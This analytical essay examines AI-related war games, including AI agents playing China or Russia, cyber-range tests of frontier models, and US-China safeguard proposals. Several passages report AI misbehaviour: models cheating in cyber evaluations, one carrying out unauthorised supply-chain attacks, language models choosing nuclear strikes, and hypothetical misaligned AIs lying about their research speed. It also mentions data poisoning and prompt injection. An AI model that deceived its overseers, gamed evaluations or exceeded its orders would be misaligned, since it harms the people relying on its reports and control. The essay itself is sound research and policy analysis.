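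The scenario begins in summer 2027, when Chinese forces hold their largest exercise yet around Taiwan, in effect cutting the island off. American intelligence detects preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that US forces would need. Each side had a limited number of tokens to spread over ten targets. Five were ordinary, such as ports, airports and freight railways. The other five concerned AI and included misinformation, logistics software and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads). A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

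| Move | Washington | Red Kraken |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Spread its defences over transport and AI systems | Concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days |
| **2** | Protected the main transport hubs but left key commercial services exposed | Attacked the ports again, and the software and IT firms that connect shippers, carriers and the government |
| **3** | Kept defending a broad range of targets | Attacked undefended AI logistics software, to corrupt the data behind cargo schedules |

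By the end, Red Kraken was trying to stop American planners' trains and cranes and also to make the planners act on false information. CSIS thinks this would suit Beijing because a delay of a few days matters when troops and munitions have to reach the ports, and because officials would lose more time working out whether China was sending a signal or starting a war.

But the token rules gave the attacker a large advantage. If each side had 20 tokens and Washington put two on every target, Red Kraken could win four targets by putting five tokens on each. Because Red Kraken could also put all 20 on one target, Washington would need 18 on each, or 180 in total, to be safe everywhere. A simple program that looked for the weakest defence would also have done well, without any information about China.

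CSIS concludes that the exercise showed how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing. One session, with no reported comparison to the moves of a human team of China specialists, is weak support for that. Some of the agent's attacks resembled real Chinese operations, but it had learned from records of such operations. The rules also required Beijing to attack, so the exercise provides no evidence about whether it would choose to.

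### An AI Russia in front of experts

George Mason University's National Security Institute asked specialists to judge its AI adversary. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from NATO countries. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform with a naval escort in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The game covered about a day of crisis in five turns.

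When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way and protested at the UN Security Council. It also banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and began underwater operations that Moscow could deny. These moves split the NATO players between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the argument in public. The attachés and the outside experts on Russia found this mix of pressure and deniability realistic.

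They found the AI's temperament much less realistic. It was logical and measured, never made a nuclear threat and never tried private contact between leaders. Experts pointed out that the Kremlin often takes sudden risks to avoid humiliation. The AI also raised the pressure step by step almost regardless of what NATO did. It once proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment, which served no obvious Russian purpose.

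In the George Mason study, the AI avoided even a nuclear threat. Wolfe attributes this caution partly to the instructions, which included a penalty for escalation based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Payne's scoring rewarded the more extreme move, and the models used nuclear weapons. The two studies used different models and different crises, so comparing them can't prove that the incentives caused the difference, but League and Dawson's results also suggest that they did.

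Wolfe's other explanation is that language models learn from a broad range of texts and so tend towards rational, consensus answers. Panda and Reddie also blame the training texts, but for recklessness rather than overcaution. The texts may well matter, but we can't use an explanation that fits both behaviours to predict what the next model will do.

### Whether policy should rest on such games

CSIS wants Congress to test draft bills against a capable AI opponent while writing them. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that no war game that relies on a language model should inform policy, military planning or crisis response without an auditable safety case, a documented argument that outsiders can check. Matlin would use open-ended games to look for faults in AI systems that might influence real decisions.

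One of Matlin's concerns is that models can also adjudicate. A model that both plays and referees decides what an actor attempts and what happens as a result, and its rulings can escalate the crisis. Human facilitators can cause the same problem, but players can at least ask them to explain their decisions. At George Mason, the AI's explanations mostly described what a move achieved and left out why it had rejected the alternatives, so the NATO players struggled to work out Russia's intentions.

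Red Kraken's best-justified use is therefore finding gaps in a defence, because people can check whether a gap exists. If the agent finds an unprotected logistics system, that is useful even if Beijing would never have thought to attack it. Using the agent to predict which law would deter Beijing would require evidence that it behaves like Chinese leaders. Panda and Reddie see more promise in supporting roles, such as drafting injects, looking for contradictions in a scenario before play, and finding patterns in hundreds of pages of notes.

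League and Dawson think games without people belong to the subject, because they expect people to make more and more decisions together with AI systems, which makes the systems' habits worth studying for their own sake. They found one habit that would be awkward in an AGI crisis. In their Napoleonic games, the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the state of the game, as if following the historical record.

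No AGI crisis has happened for a model to repeat, but it may have learned the plot of AI 2027 from the scenario itself or from the many discussions of it. League and Dawson suggest starting from a historical record and changing it step by step until the model stops repeating what happened. Designers could do the same with a published AGI scenario, for instance by giving China the lead and checking whether the model playing Beijing still tries to steal an American AI system.

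## Which moves escalated the crises and which calmed them

The exercises and scenarios have very different rules, but the same moves keep coming up. In the table below, "played" means people chose the move during a game, "written" means an author chose it, and "recommended" means players advised it but nobody acted as the rival who would have had to respond.

| Move | Case | What the other side did | Result |
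|---|---|---|---|
| **Total chip cut-off** | Intelligence Rising, Paris (played) | The facilitator raised the odds that China would invade Taiwan | The race went on until an unsafe AI killed everyone |
| **Tighter chip controls** | Warsaw game (played) | China made more chips and bought components from the EU | A later pause collapsed and war looked close |
| **Theft of a model** | AI 2027 (written) | The US launched cyberattacks | Both sides moved forces around Taiwan, but neither fired |
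| **Covert sabotage** | AI 2027 (written) | China had already cut its main site off from outside networks | Little damage |
| **Invasion of Taiwan** | Intelligence Rising (played) | American companies lost much of their chip supply | AI progress slowed but seldom stopped |
| **Crash programme** | Two Moonshots (recommended replies) | Some American players wanted to counter China, others to reach an understanding | Nobody played China's reply |
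| **Leaked warning** | AI 2027 (written) | China and others called for a pause | A 6–4 vote, which went a different way in each ending |
| **Late talks** | Intelligence Rising (played) | Someone often broke the deal | Cyber or military conflict in the closing minutes |
| **Back channel to Beijing** | Robot Insurgency (recommended) | Nobody played Beijing | Unknown |
| **Early treaty with strict checks** | Intelligence Rising (played) | Rivals signed after years of building trust | The best chance of a good ending |
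| **Pause led by Washington** | AI Futures Project game (played) | China failed to win support for a counterproposal | Humans won easily |
| **Worldwide chip inspections** | Plan A (written) | China signs, though the authors expect it to try to cheat | Superintelligence arrives ten years later |

Players chose many of the escalating moves themselves. There is less evidence that the calming moves work. Treaties and pauses have worked in a few games, but the most detailed design, Plan A's chip inspections, appears only in a written scenario.

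### Chip cut-offs, theft and sabotage

A rival learns immediately from a chip cut-off that another government means to hold it back, but the harm builds slowly because chips already in the country keep working. Suppose China has 100 units of computing power and adds 10 a month, 6 of them imported. Six months after a cut-off, it has 124 units instead of 160, or 22.5% less. After two years, it has 196 instead of 340, or 42% less. China therefore has a strong reason and plenty of time to respond.

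The games suggest two responses to a total cut-off. In Paris, as TIME reported, the moderator judged that an invasion of Taiwan had become more likely, while the Chinese players in Warsaw looked for other suppliers. Finding suppliers would do China much less harm than war, so a real government would probably try it first. Once Washington has imposed a total cut-off, it can also no longer threaten one. It could still offer to lift the cut-off, but if China kept advancing, Washington would have few stronger measures left short of sabotage or force.

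Theft sends no signal until the victim notices it. It can give the thief the product of years of research within hours, and the victim loses lead time it might have used for safety work. China is the thief in AI 2027 and in the AI Futures Project's exercise. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, and that it also have diplomatic channels with China on AI. A government can do both, but if Beijing caught American spies copying a model, it would have good reason to keep American inspectors out of its data centres. An exercise with China in the lead could give the American players both options and test whether using one undermines the other.

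Sabotage delays a rival only until it repairs the damage. In quite a few games of Intelligence Rising, the side in second place attacked when the leader was close to finishing its system and slower remedies no longer seemed useful. A failed attack is worse than none, because it reveals hostility and leaves the rival's programme running. The victim may also be unable to tell a limited attack on a laboratory from the start of a war.

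CNAS wants officials to hold an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The exercise would need a Chinese team that could retaliate, since the downside of sabotage depends mostly on China's response.

### Force and crash programmes

Military force can take chips, factories and data centres from a rival, but it leaves the rival's knowledge largely intact. It also persuades both governments that they have very little time. This may be why the facilitators of Intelligence Rising could not recall a military conflict that improved a game's ending. In one of the AI Futures Project's games, missile strikes gave the two countries a new reason to fight over Taiwan.

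A crash programme takes nothing from the rival directly, but its deadline shortens the time the other government thinks it has. In Two Moonshots, players who expected a lasting first-mover advantage were ready to bypass normal government procedures to meet a Chinese target of 12 months. CNAS disputes that the advantage would last, arguing that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence by finding valuable tasks the system could do more cheaply than the alternatives. If CNAS is right, the country in second place still has time to respond after its rival succeeds.

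The usual answer to a crash programme is another one, and the rival can't easily tell whether the second is defensive.

### Disclosure and direct talks

Disclosing a dangerous AI system gives a rival a reason to cooperate, but also information about what the system can do. If the disclosure comes early, both governments have time to investigate. In AI 2027, a whistleblower makes the disclosure when China is only about two months behind, so America could lose its lead if it paused to check the evidence.

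Governments also have to decide what to tell their own citizens. Smith and colleagues report that players in two runs of Robot Insurgency wanted public messages ready in advance but could not agree on what to ask people to do. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous robots and vehicles, while others feared vigilantes would wreck machines needed to end the crisis. A government still arguing about this might delay warning Beijing for fear that the news would leak.

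In the AI 2027 scenario, China wants a deal most when it is falling behind, which is when Washington sees the least need for one. Talks should be more likely to succeed while neither side can be sure who will lead, although a government that feels safe may not bother to hold them.

### Verified limits and a pause

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In RAND's formal model of the race, cooperation is possible only when both countries share catastrophic risks. Governments that agree on restraint would still need a way to catch cheating, because players often cheated on treaties in the game Intelligence Rising.

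Verification calms a rivalry by giving each government more warning. If inspectors would notice a secret programme a year before it could succeed, neither government has to race in case the other has already started. But the inspection equipment has to be built first, so governments that start building it only after a crisis begins may have to trust each other when they are most suspicious.

The leading country gives up more than anyone else in a pause. The pause that worked in the AI Futures Project's game came from an American government that already feared AI, while the one in Warsaw followed a dispute over chips and soon collapsed. Two runs are too few to establish why the outcomes differed, but the American government's fear of AI and the chip dispute are both plausible reasons.

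Plan A would protect its pause by putting each country's data centres within easy reach of the other's army. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that this could encourage governments to seize or destroy the sites during a false alarm. Data centres in Canada and Mongolia would be both valuable and exposed, unlike nuclear missiles on submarines, and each owner would have to act before the other side's troops arrived.

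### Conceding, and getting help from allies

Players rarely give way. In Intelligence Rising, no team with a finished system held it back for safety reasons, and the rules don't allow a shared victory. Payne's language models never used any of their eight conciliatory options. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that the models de-escalated 25% of the time after an opponent used nuclear weapons. Since they made no concessions, they must have chosen less violent attacks or threats.

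Real crises sometimes end with a concession that one side can hide. In 1962 the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba after President Kennedy publicly promised not to invade the island and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. A game that makes every move public, or takes points from the side that yields, can't easily end that way. Designers could let teams make secret offers and score each team on whether its country ends the game safe, even if it did not win.

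Allies seldom change the result either. In the successful pause, Brazil was too afraid of Washington to support China's proposal. In the Warsaw game, components from the EU gave China a way around American controls, but the game still ended close to war. Smaller countries matter most in the follow-up to AI 2027, where more than a dozen of them adopt a rogue AI that Washington has shut down. According to the same critique, Plan A uses Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations without considering that their governments might refuse.

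Designers have practical reasons to leave allies out, but the Netherlands alone could weaken an American cut-off by letting the Dutch company ASML keep selling the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government might also refuse to help with a cut-off until Washington agreed to talks.

### The expert dialogue's safeguards

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In September two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), they want the US and Chinese governments to prepare for an AI incident that leaves leaders only minutes to decide whether the other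 side has attacked.

Sisson would let only people launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because two governments could use the same phrase for very different amounts of machine autonomy. Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

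Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. He worries that one country's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. A government could use the hotline to explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly promised in 1971 to notify each other of unexplained nuclear incidents.

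A hotline can't keep up with two automated systems exchanging attacks in seconds. It would work better alongside Sisson's rule, since a person who has to approve an attack also has a chance to call the other side.

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that hotlines work with China, whose officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in 2023. She wrote that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days or longer. That delay would do the most damage if a Chinese AI system caused the incident, because Washington would be waiting for an explanation. If an American system caused it, a Chinese officer would only have to answer and take a message, which nobody did in 2023.

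Washington's own problem is that it divides AI among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other offices, whereas China's foreign ministry handles it in its arms control department. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when AsiaOne reported on them, but days later the two announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

### Which proposals exercises have tried

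Lonergan would judge these arrangements as confidence-building measures, which aim to prevent accidental escalation. By that standard, a channel could succeed even if both countries kept racing. An exercise would need to include an accident to test the channel, and few exercises have come close to doing so.

| Proposal | Closest thing in an exercise |
|---|---|
| **Hotline for AI incidents** | Robot Insurgency players asked for a back channel. Payne's models could explain an accident publicly, but sometimes exploited the confusion |
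| **Human approval for cyberattacks on vital systems** | Cyberattacks happen in every AI Futures Project game, but the published accounts mention no such rule |
| **No AI decision to use nuclear weapons** | Payne's games do the opposite, because AI plays the leaders |
| **Shared definition of human control** | None |
| **Regular dialogue** | Early trust-building in Intelligence Rising, which often preceded good endings |

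By 2040 in Plan A, the governments let an aligned AI refuse a leader's order to launch nuclear weapons. Jiang's wording of the nuclear rule would allow this, since the AI could only prevent nuclear use, but a strict promise that people always have the final say would rule it out. The US and Chinese governments would need to settle which they mean before relying on a phrase such as "human control".

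Game designers could test the hotline fairly easily by giving an American and a Chinese team a private line, simulating an accident with a Chinese AI system, and making the Chinese team wait a turn before answering. Other groups could play the same accident with an immediate answer or with no line. If the delayed answer led to as much retaliation as having no line, the governments would need to agree in advance on a short holding message that a duty officer could send without waiting for the leadership.

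## How games decide what an unknown AGI can do

Whether sabotage, a pause or a telephone call to Beijing is sensible depends on how good the rival's AI is. Nobody knows what an AGI could do in a crisis, so the organisers of a game have to decide. Some write its abilities into the briefing, and others make rules for research and roll dice. They can also have a referee rule case by case with the help of a numerical forecast, or have someone at the table play the AI and choose what it does.

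### One intelligence report, three research speeds

In the earlier invented example of a laboratory near Hefei, American intelligence reports that AI systems there now do most of the research, and the president's advisers have to recommend a response. How alarmed they should be depends on how much faster automation makes the research, which game designers usually express as a multiple of normal speed. In three months, a laboratory working at five times normal speed makes 15 months' worth of progress, while one working at one and a half times normal speed makes four and a half months' worth.

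The advisers also need to know how far behind the laboratory started. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found this year that two Chinese models with public weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models that leading companies had released four to seven months earlier. Suppose the Hefei laboratory starts six months behind the best American company, and the Americans continue at normal speed.

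| Research speed in Hefei | Progress in three months | Position after three months | Time until it draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5 times normal** | 4.5 months' worth | 4.5 months behind | 12 months |
| **3 times normal** | 9 months' worth | Level | 3 months |
| **5 times normal** | 15 months' worth | 6 months ahead | 6 weeks |

Washington can check the intelligence and open talks if it has a year, but it may not manage either in six weeks. The speed of progress also changes how much sabotage achieves. If a cyberattack stops work for two weeks, a laboratory moving at five times normal speed loses ten weeks' worth of normal progress, while one moving at one and a half times normal speed loses three. Players who accept the higher speed will find an attack more tempting, even though the intelligence report is the same.

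The American company probably uses AI in its own research too. If AI makes that research 1.7 times as fast, the factor Lifland and colleagues calculated in November, a Chinese laboratory working at 1.5 times normal speed never catches up. A Chinese laboratory working at five times normal speed still leads by almost four months at the end of the quarter.

### Writing the answer into the briefing

RAND's designers decide what the AI can do before the game starts. Smith and colleagues explain that the Day After scenarios cover several levels of AI progress, and that the level depends on the problem the players are meant to face. In the Hefei scenario, the expert who briefs the players might tell them that research is running at five times normal speed. Every group would then face the same AI, so RAND could compare their advice, and nobody would have to invent the AI's abilities during the game.

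Players can't discover that the briefing was wrong, though. Real advisers would probably get a range, with at least one agency dissenting, and might spend most of the meeting arguing about it. A single figure cuts that argument short, and a high one like "five times" favours whoever already wanted to act, while a low one like "one and a half times" favours whoever wanted to wait.

Leaving the number out doesn't solve the problem, because each player then assumes their own. In Two Moonshots, players' definitions of AGI affected how much time they thought they had. A game may also introduce the number by accident. RAND lets players question the expert, and if someone asks how fast the laboratory is working, one expert may say "several times faster" and another "we don't know". Two groups that seemed to play the same scenario would then have played different ones. RAND could avoid this by scripting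 answers to the most likely questions, including the answer that the agencies disagree.

### Dice and a technology tree

In Intelligence Rising, the designers choose which technologies can exist, and players' investments and dice rolls determine when they appear. For the version behind the 43 games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues simplified the technology tree into two lanes, each with ascending levels. One lane covers language and models of the world, and the other covers systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The designers also listed "concerns", harmful side effects of particular applications that players can try to reduce.

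Suppose the game added a card for automated research that gave a team two more points of AI talent. Under the 2019 rules, if a single success is enough, a Chinese team with two points has a 56% chance of finishing its next project, and the card raises this to 80%. The American players may not know about it, since teams can keep their research secret and have the facilitator resolve it privately. A rumour from Hefei could therefore be false in this game, whereas the organisers of a RAND briefing would have to plan a false rumour beforehand.

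In a two-year round, the laboratory would do ten years' worth of research at five times normal speed, or three years' worth at one and a half times. Unless the rules let a team climb several levels in one round, either speed only improves its chance of reaching the next level. This helps the team in second place, because it can always respond before the next round, when in reality it might have only six weeks.

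Players who can see the tree also know more than any government does. Radically transformative AI sits at the top of the chart, so they know that it is possible and which advances lead to it. A player who suspects that AI progress will stall cannot be right. Still, CSER reports that fixed rules made games more consistent and let people with less expertise run them.

### A referee with a forecast

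The AI Futures Project leaves most rulings to the facilitator but takes the pace of research from its own forecast. The game in which Adler played the AI followed the timetable of AI 2027. In that scenario, AI makes OpenBrain's work on algorithms 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, then three times and, by spring 2027, four times as fast. A referee can use these figures to answer the American players quickly. If Hefei has a system that quadruples the pace, it can do a year's work on algorithms in three months.

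The words "on algorithms" matter because AI also improves when companies buy more computing power, and automating research doesn't make chips arrive any sooner. If half of normal progress comes from algorithms and half from computing power, speeding up the algorithms fivefold turns three months into nine months' worth of overall progress. A referee who multiplied everything by five would get fifteen months, which in the Hefei case would put China half a year ahead instead of level.

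The referee must then decide what the extra progress lets a system do. Nobody can tell from a research multiplier whether a system could track American submarines or only write better software, but an American player who hears "15 months ahead" may assume it can track submarines. The referee's decision is an opinion, but it seems more certain than it is because players hear it with a number.

People can dispute a forecast's inputs and check them against later events, but they can't check a facilitator's hunch about submarines in the same way. For example, one reviewer of the AI Futures Project's work objected to how it extended scores on RE-bench, a test with seven tasks in machine-learning engineering. The team had used an S-shaped curve, a choice based on work with older models such as GPT-4, and the reviewer thought this put the arrival of superhuman coders too early. By this autumn, the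 forecast looked better than the objection.

### A player who speaks for the AI

If a participant plays the AI in Hefei, the laboratory's managers can ask it how fast it is working, and it can lie. An AI that wants more computing power might exaggerate its speed, and one that fears an American attack might understate it. American officials would then have to judge a claim that came from an untrustworthy AI and reached them through nervous laboratory managers and a spy.

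The player controlling an AI can also refuse to speed up its development. In one tabletop exercise described on LessWrong, all the AIs were misaligned, and they declined to improve themselves rapidly because they doubted that they could control the resulting superintelligence. A referee who raised the AIs' abilities on a fixed schedule would have missed this possibility. The same worry might or might not slow a real misaligned system, but most forecasts of research speed leave it out.

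Organisers can partly make up for the limits of a human playing the AI, such as Adler, by giving that player extra time, a view of other teams' notes or more dice. If one die gives a one-in-three chance of success, three dice give about 70%. Extra dice represent an AI that carries out its plans more reliably, but they don't give the player a plan that nobody in the room would have thought of.

In 2023, *The Treacherous Turn is finished* announced a game in which several players control one misaligned AI. A group will usually think of more things the AI could do than one person would, but a single game master plays all the humans who try to stop it, and so has to guess how the rest of the world would respond.

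Having a human play the AGI probably makes the game easier for the governments, since a real superintelligence would find better moves. But it can also help the AGI, because the other players may trust a likeable colleague more readily than a system in a data centre, and they can't easily forget that they are talking to a person.

### Players learn what the designers believe

A player who leaves a game convinced that AI will advance very fast has learned the game designers' view, which may be correct. Players in Adler's game could question whether the AI was friendly but not whether it would advance quickly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that the facilitators of Intelligence Rising steer the story, "both explicitly and implicitly".

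The same problem affects assumptions about whose AI is safe. A critic quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* complains that Chinese AI in the story is always misaligned while American AI might be aligned, so worrying about safety becomes a reason to want America to win. This is a fair criticism of the two original endings. Designers could avoid the bias by drawing the goals of the American and Chinese systems from the same list with the same odds, which would be easy because the AI player already makes a random draw.

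Designers could treat speed the same way. After one tabletop game about AI, a player reported that assumptions about technology had a big effect on events, especially assumptions about when abilities such as superhuman persuasion appeared. A reader liked the idea of rolling a die during the game to choose between several plausible options. For Hefei, the facilitator could secretly roll one die. A one or two would mean 1.5 times normal speed, a three or four would mean three times, and a five or six would mean five times. After three months, China would be equally likely to be behind, level or ahead, and Washington would know only the odds.

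An American team in that position would need a response that was tolerable in all three cases. Attacking immediately would risk a war over a laboratory that might be 12 months from catching up. Waiting three months for certainty would be a mistake one time in three. The organisers could also compare groups that had received the same intelligence but faced different speeds. If teams ordered an attack before they could tell how fast the laboratory was, fear of the highest speed probably influenced them more than the actual speed did.

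### Inventing abilities against the clock

A facilitator who rules case by case has very little time for each ruling. If a dozen players each try two things in a half-hour round, and the facilitator has ten minutes to work out the results, each action gets 25 seconds.

Suppose an American player proposes to poison the Hefei laboratory's training data, so that its AI quietly gives researchers wrong answers. The facilitator has to decide whether this is technically possible, whether the laboratory's own AI would notice, and how many weeks of work the Chinese would lose. A specialist might want a month to think about the second question alone. The player who spent more than six hours in one of the AI Futures Project's games complained about rushed rulings like this one.

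Quick rulings probably favour confident players and those whose ideas the facilitator has already considered. A strange but sound plan may fail because nobody knows enough about it to judge it quickly. Few people are well versed in speculative AI research, business strategy and relations between great powers, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that ruling in real time is hard when a game spans all three.

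Larger war games use a white cell, one or more people whose only job is to judge moves. Two or three specialists could split the Hefei questions between them, and players who distrusted the facilitator might accept their answer. Some games use a matrix, a table that sets a move's chance of success according to the resources behind it. Both methods add little expense compared with the players' time. Organisers could also write down every ruling and reuse it, so that data poisoning worked the same way in the next game. A language model could make rulings faster, but they would still be guesses.

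### What a hacking test can replace

Some of these guesses are no longer necessary. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander expected AI to scare people with hacking before bioterrorism, and hacking is now one of the abilities outsiders can measure best.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest test so far, a simulated network belonging to a fictional research company. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, which, unlike earlier ones, had no weak route for the AI to find. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every run they completed, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The median GPT-6.2 Astra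 run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

A model that succeeds 12 times in a row may still fail sometimes. A model with a 78% chance of breaking in on each attempt would have about a 1 in 20 chance of 12 straight successes. A cautious designer might therefore let such an attack succeed on a roll of two or higher on one six-sided die, an 83% chance. In the first version of the Hefei game, the facilitator needed a four or higher.

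That rule applies only to a network like AISI's. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the conditions, most of which affect how a designer should use the result.

| Condition of the test | What it means for a game |
|---|---|
| **The models' safeguards were off** | Realistic for a government's own system, too generous for a player using a public model |
| **Automated protection, but no people or AI responding to the attack** | Success should be harder against a network that someone is watching |
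| **A router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended** | A well-configured network might take longer or hold out |
| **Software updates dated from before September 2026, and one Windows defence was off** | Up-to-date targets should be harder |
| **A small network with no cloud services or real users** | A large company or a power grid needs its own rule |
| **One narrow goal, an administrator's scrambled password** | Stealing a model or stopping a factory takes further steps |

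AISI also thinks that a bigger budget, better software around the model or a human guiding it could improve the results. A state attacking its main rival would spend more than $168. AISI's earlier work found that raising the limit on computing power changed how capable a model appeared to be.

The choice of test can greatly change how capable an AI appears. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones in tests on real software and hardware. A designer who looked only at AISI's result might make the AI unstoppable, while one who looked only at Irregular's hardest challenges might make it harmless. A game could use both results by making the AI's success depend on the kind of target the player chooses. AISI also reported in July that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so designers should check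 how a model earned its score before they base a rule on it.

Published thresholds can help define the top of the scale. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this standard. If an inject told the American team that the Hefei system was "Critical" by OpenAI's definition, the players would at least share a definition of what it could do.

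Such figures go out of date quickly. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A designer who built a game on that figure in the spring would have badly underestimated the attackers of December. Estimates of the rate of progress have gone out of date just as fast. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that too. Over a year, task length grows 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Organisers who set scenarios 12 to 18 months ahead, as RAND does, need to update the figure almost every time they run one.

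In the Hefei example, the players can learn from the test what sort of break-in to prepare for, but the date still depends on the guess about speed. If the laboratory is six months behind, it needs six months' worth of normal progress to match GPT-6.2 Astra. That takes about five weeks at five times normal speed and four months at one and a half times. AISI cautions that its measured gap doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps in ability, so even the starting gap could be wrong.

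Tests can also inform the AI player. In simulations AISI reported in September, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or suppliers it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. An organiser could give the AI in Hefei a similar habit of exceeding its orders instead of choosing its goals entirely by die roll. AISI has also studied how conversational AI persuades people, but a short conversation with a volunteer is a poor guide to the influence of an AI that has advised a defence minister for a year, so organisers still have to guess at that.

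## Who plays China, and how its leaders are portrayed

Each exercise has to make its own assumptions about what Chinese leaders would do with an AI system, because no test can measure that, though hacking tests can reduce uncertainty about what the system could do to a network.

Mirror imaging means assuming that an opponent shares one's own values and way of thinking. An American who plays Xi Jinping and asks "What would I do if I were about to lose the race to AGI?" is mirror imaging, because the question assumes that Xi sees a race and expects AGI to decide it. Caricature is the opposite mistake, in which the player exaggerates the rival's supposed differences, such as ruthlessness, secrecy or obedience to one man.

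In the invented Hefei game, the Chinese players answer a cyberattack by sending warships towards Taiwan. A mirror-imaging player might do this because an American would regard two lost weeks of research as a disaster, and a caricaturing player because the Communist Party supposedly never lets an insult pass. If two groups made the same move for these different reasons, it would look like a solid finding, though neither group had learned anything about Beijing. A Chinese official who mainly wanted AI for factories might have repaired the machines and sent a protest.

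Errors in portraying China's leaders can also make a game too calm. An American playing China will probably answer a call from Washington because that seems obvious, but Chinese officials refused such calls during the 2023 balloon dispute.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) build mirror imaging into RAND's formal model of the race, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They assume that the two countries have the same information and the same view of the benefits and risks, and that exactly one of them will develop AGI. This keeps the mathematics simple, but they acknowledge that it leaves out differences between countries. Those differences could reverse the result. Chinese leaders might prefer to hold back if they put little value on being first, perhaps because they expected to copy any American AGI. American leaders who assumed that Beijing valued being first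 as much as they did would still expect a race.

### Who has supplied China's moves

| Exercise or scenario | Who decides what China does | What they bring to the part |
|---|---|---|
| **Intelligence Rising** | A team of players | Most players lived in Europe or North America |
| **Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency** | RAND's script | Nobody plays China |
| **Breakwater** | One player, if China is one of the rival powers | RAND has reportedly run it since April |
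| **AI Futures Project exercise** | One or more players | Past players include AI researchers, congressional staff and journalists |
| **Warsaw game** | Players | Leaders of the animal movement |
| **AI 2027 and Plan A** | The authors | Mostly forecasters and AI researchers |
| **Red Kraken** | An AI agent | Training on Chinese doctrine and records of Chinese cyber operations |

Published accounts seldom give the players' nationalities, so a Chinese student or a diplomat who once worked in Beijing may have played in some of these games. Red Kraken is the clearest case of organisers basing their portrayal of China on Chinese material. In the George Mason test, specialists judged how realistically an AI played an adversary, but that adversary was Russia.

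Some findings about China may therefore reflect how Westerners imagine it. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising concluded that China was better at coordinating its own side, but players who believe that Chinese companies simply obey the state would produce that result even if the rules didn't favor it. Players might also be more willing to cheat on a treaty when playing China than when playing a fictional country.

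Organisers could test this by running the same scenario twice, once with the real names and once with "Country A" and "Country B". If players broke agreements much more often when the briefing named China, their view of China would explain the difference. The nuclear choices that language models made for North Korea suggest that names affect the models too.

### Does Beijing want AGI first?

In these games, China's leaders usually want to reach AGI before the United States and expect the winner to dominate. But a government can be determined to lead in AI without believing that one breakthrough will settle the contest.

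Matthew Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues that the Chinese Communist Party has pursued AGI for years. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, listed general AI models and theory among the research aims in its national AI plan. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI was a strategic lever in global competition, and urged scientists to explore its uncharted areas. The city of Beijing supported a new institute for general AI in 2020 and adopted measures in 2023 to explore "new paths toward AGI". In April 2025 Shanghai began its own programme, and Xi urged the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI. In August 2025 the State Council set AI goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

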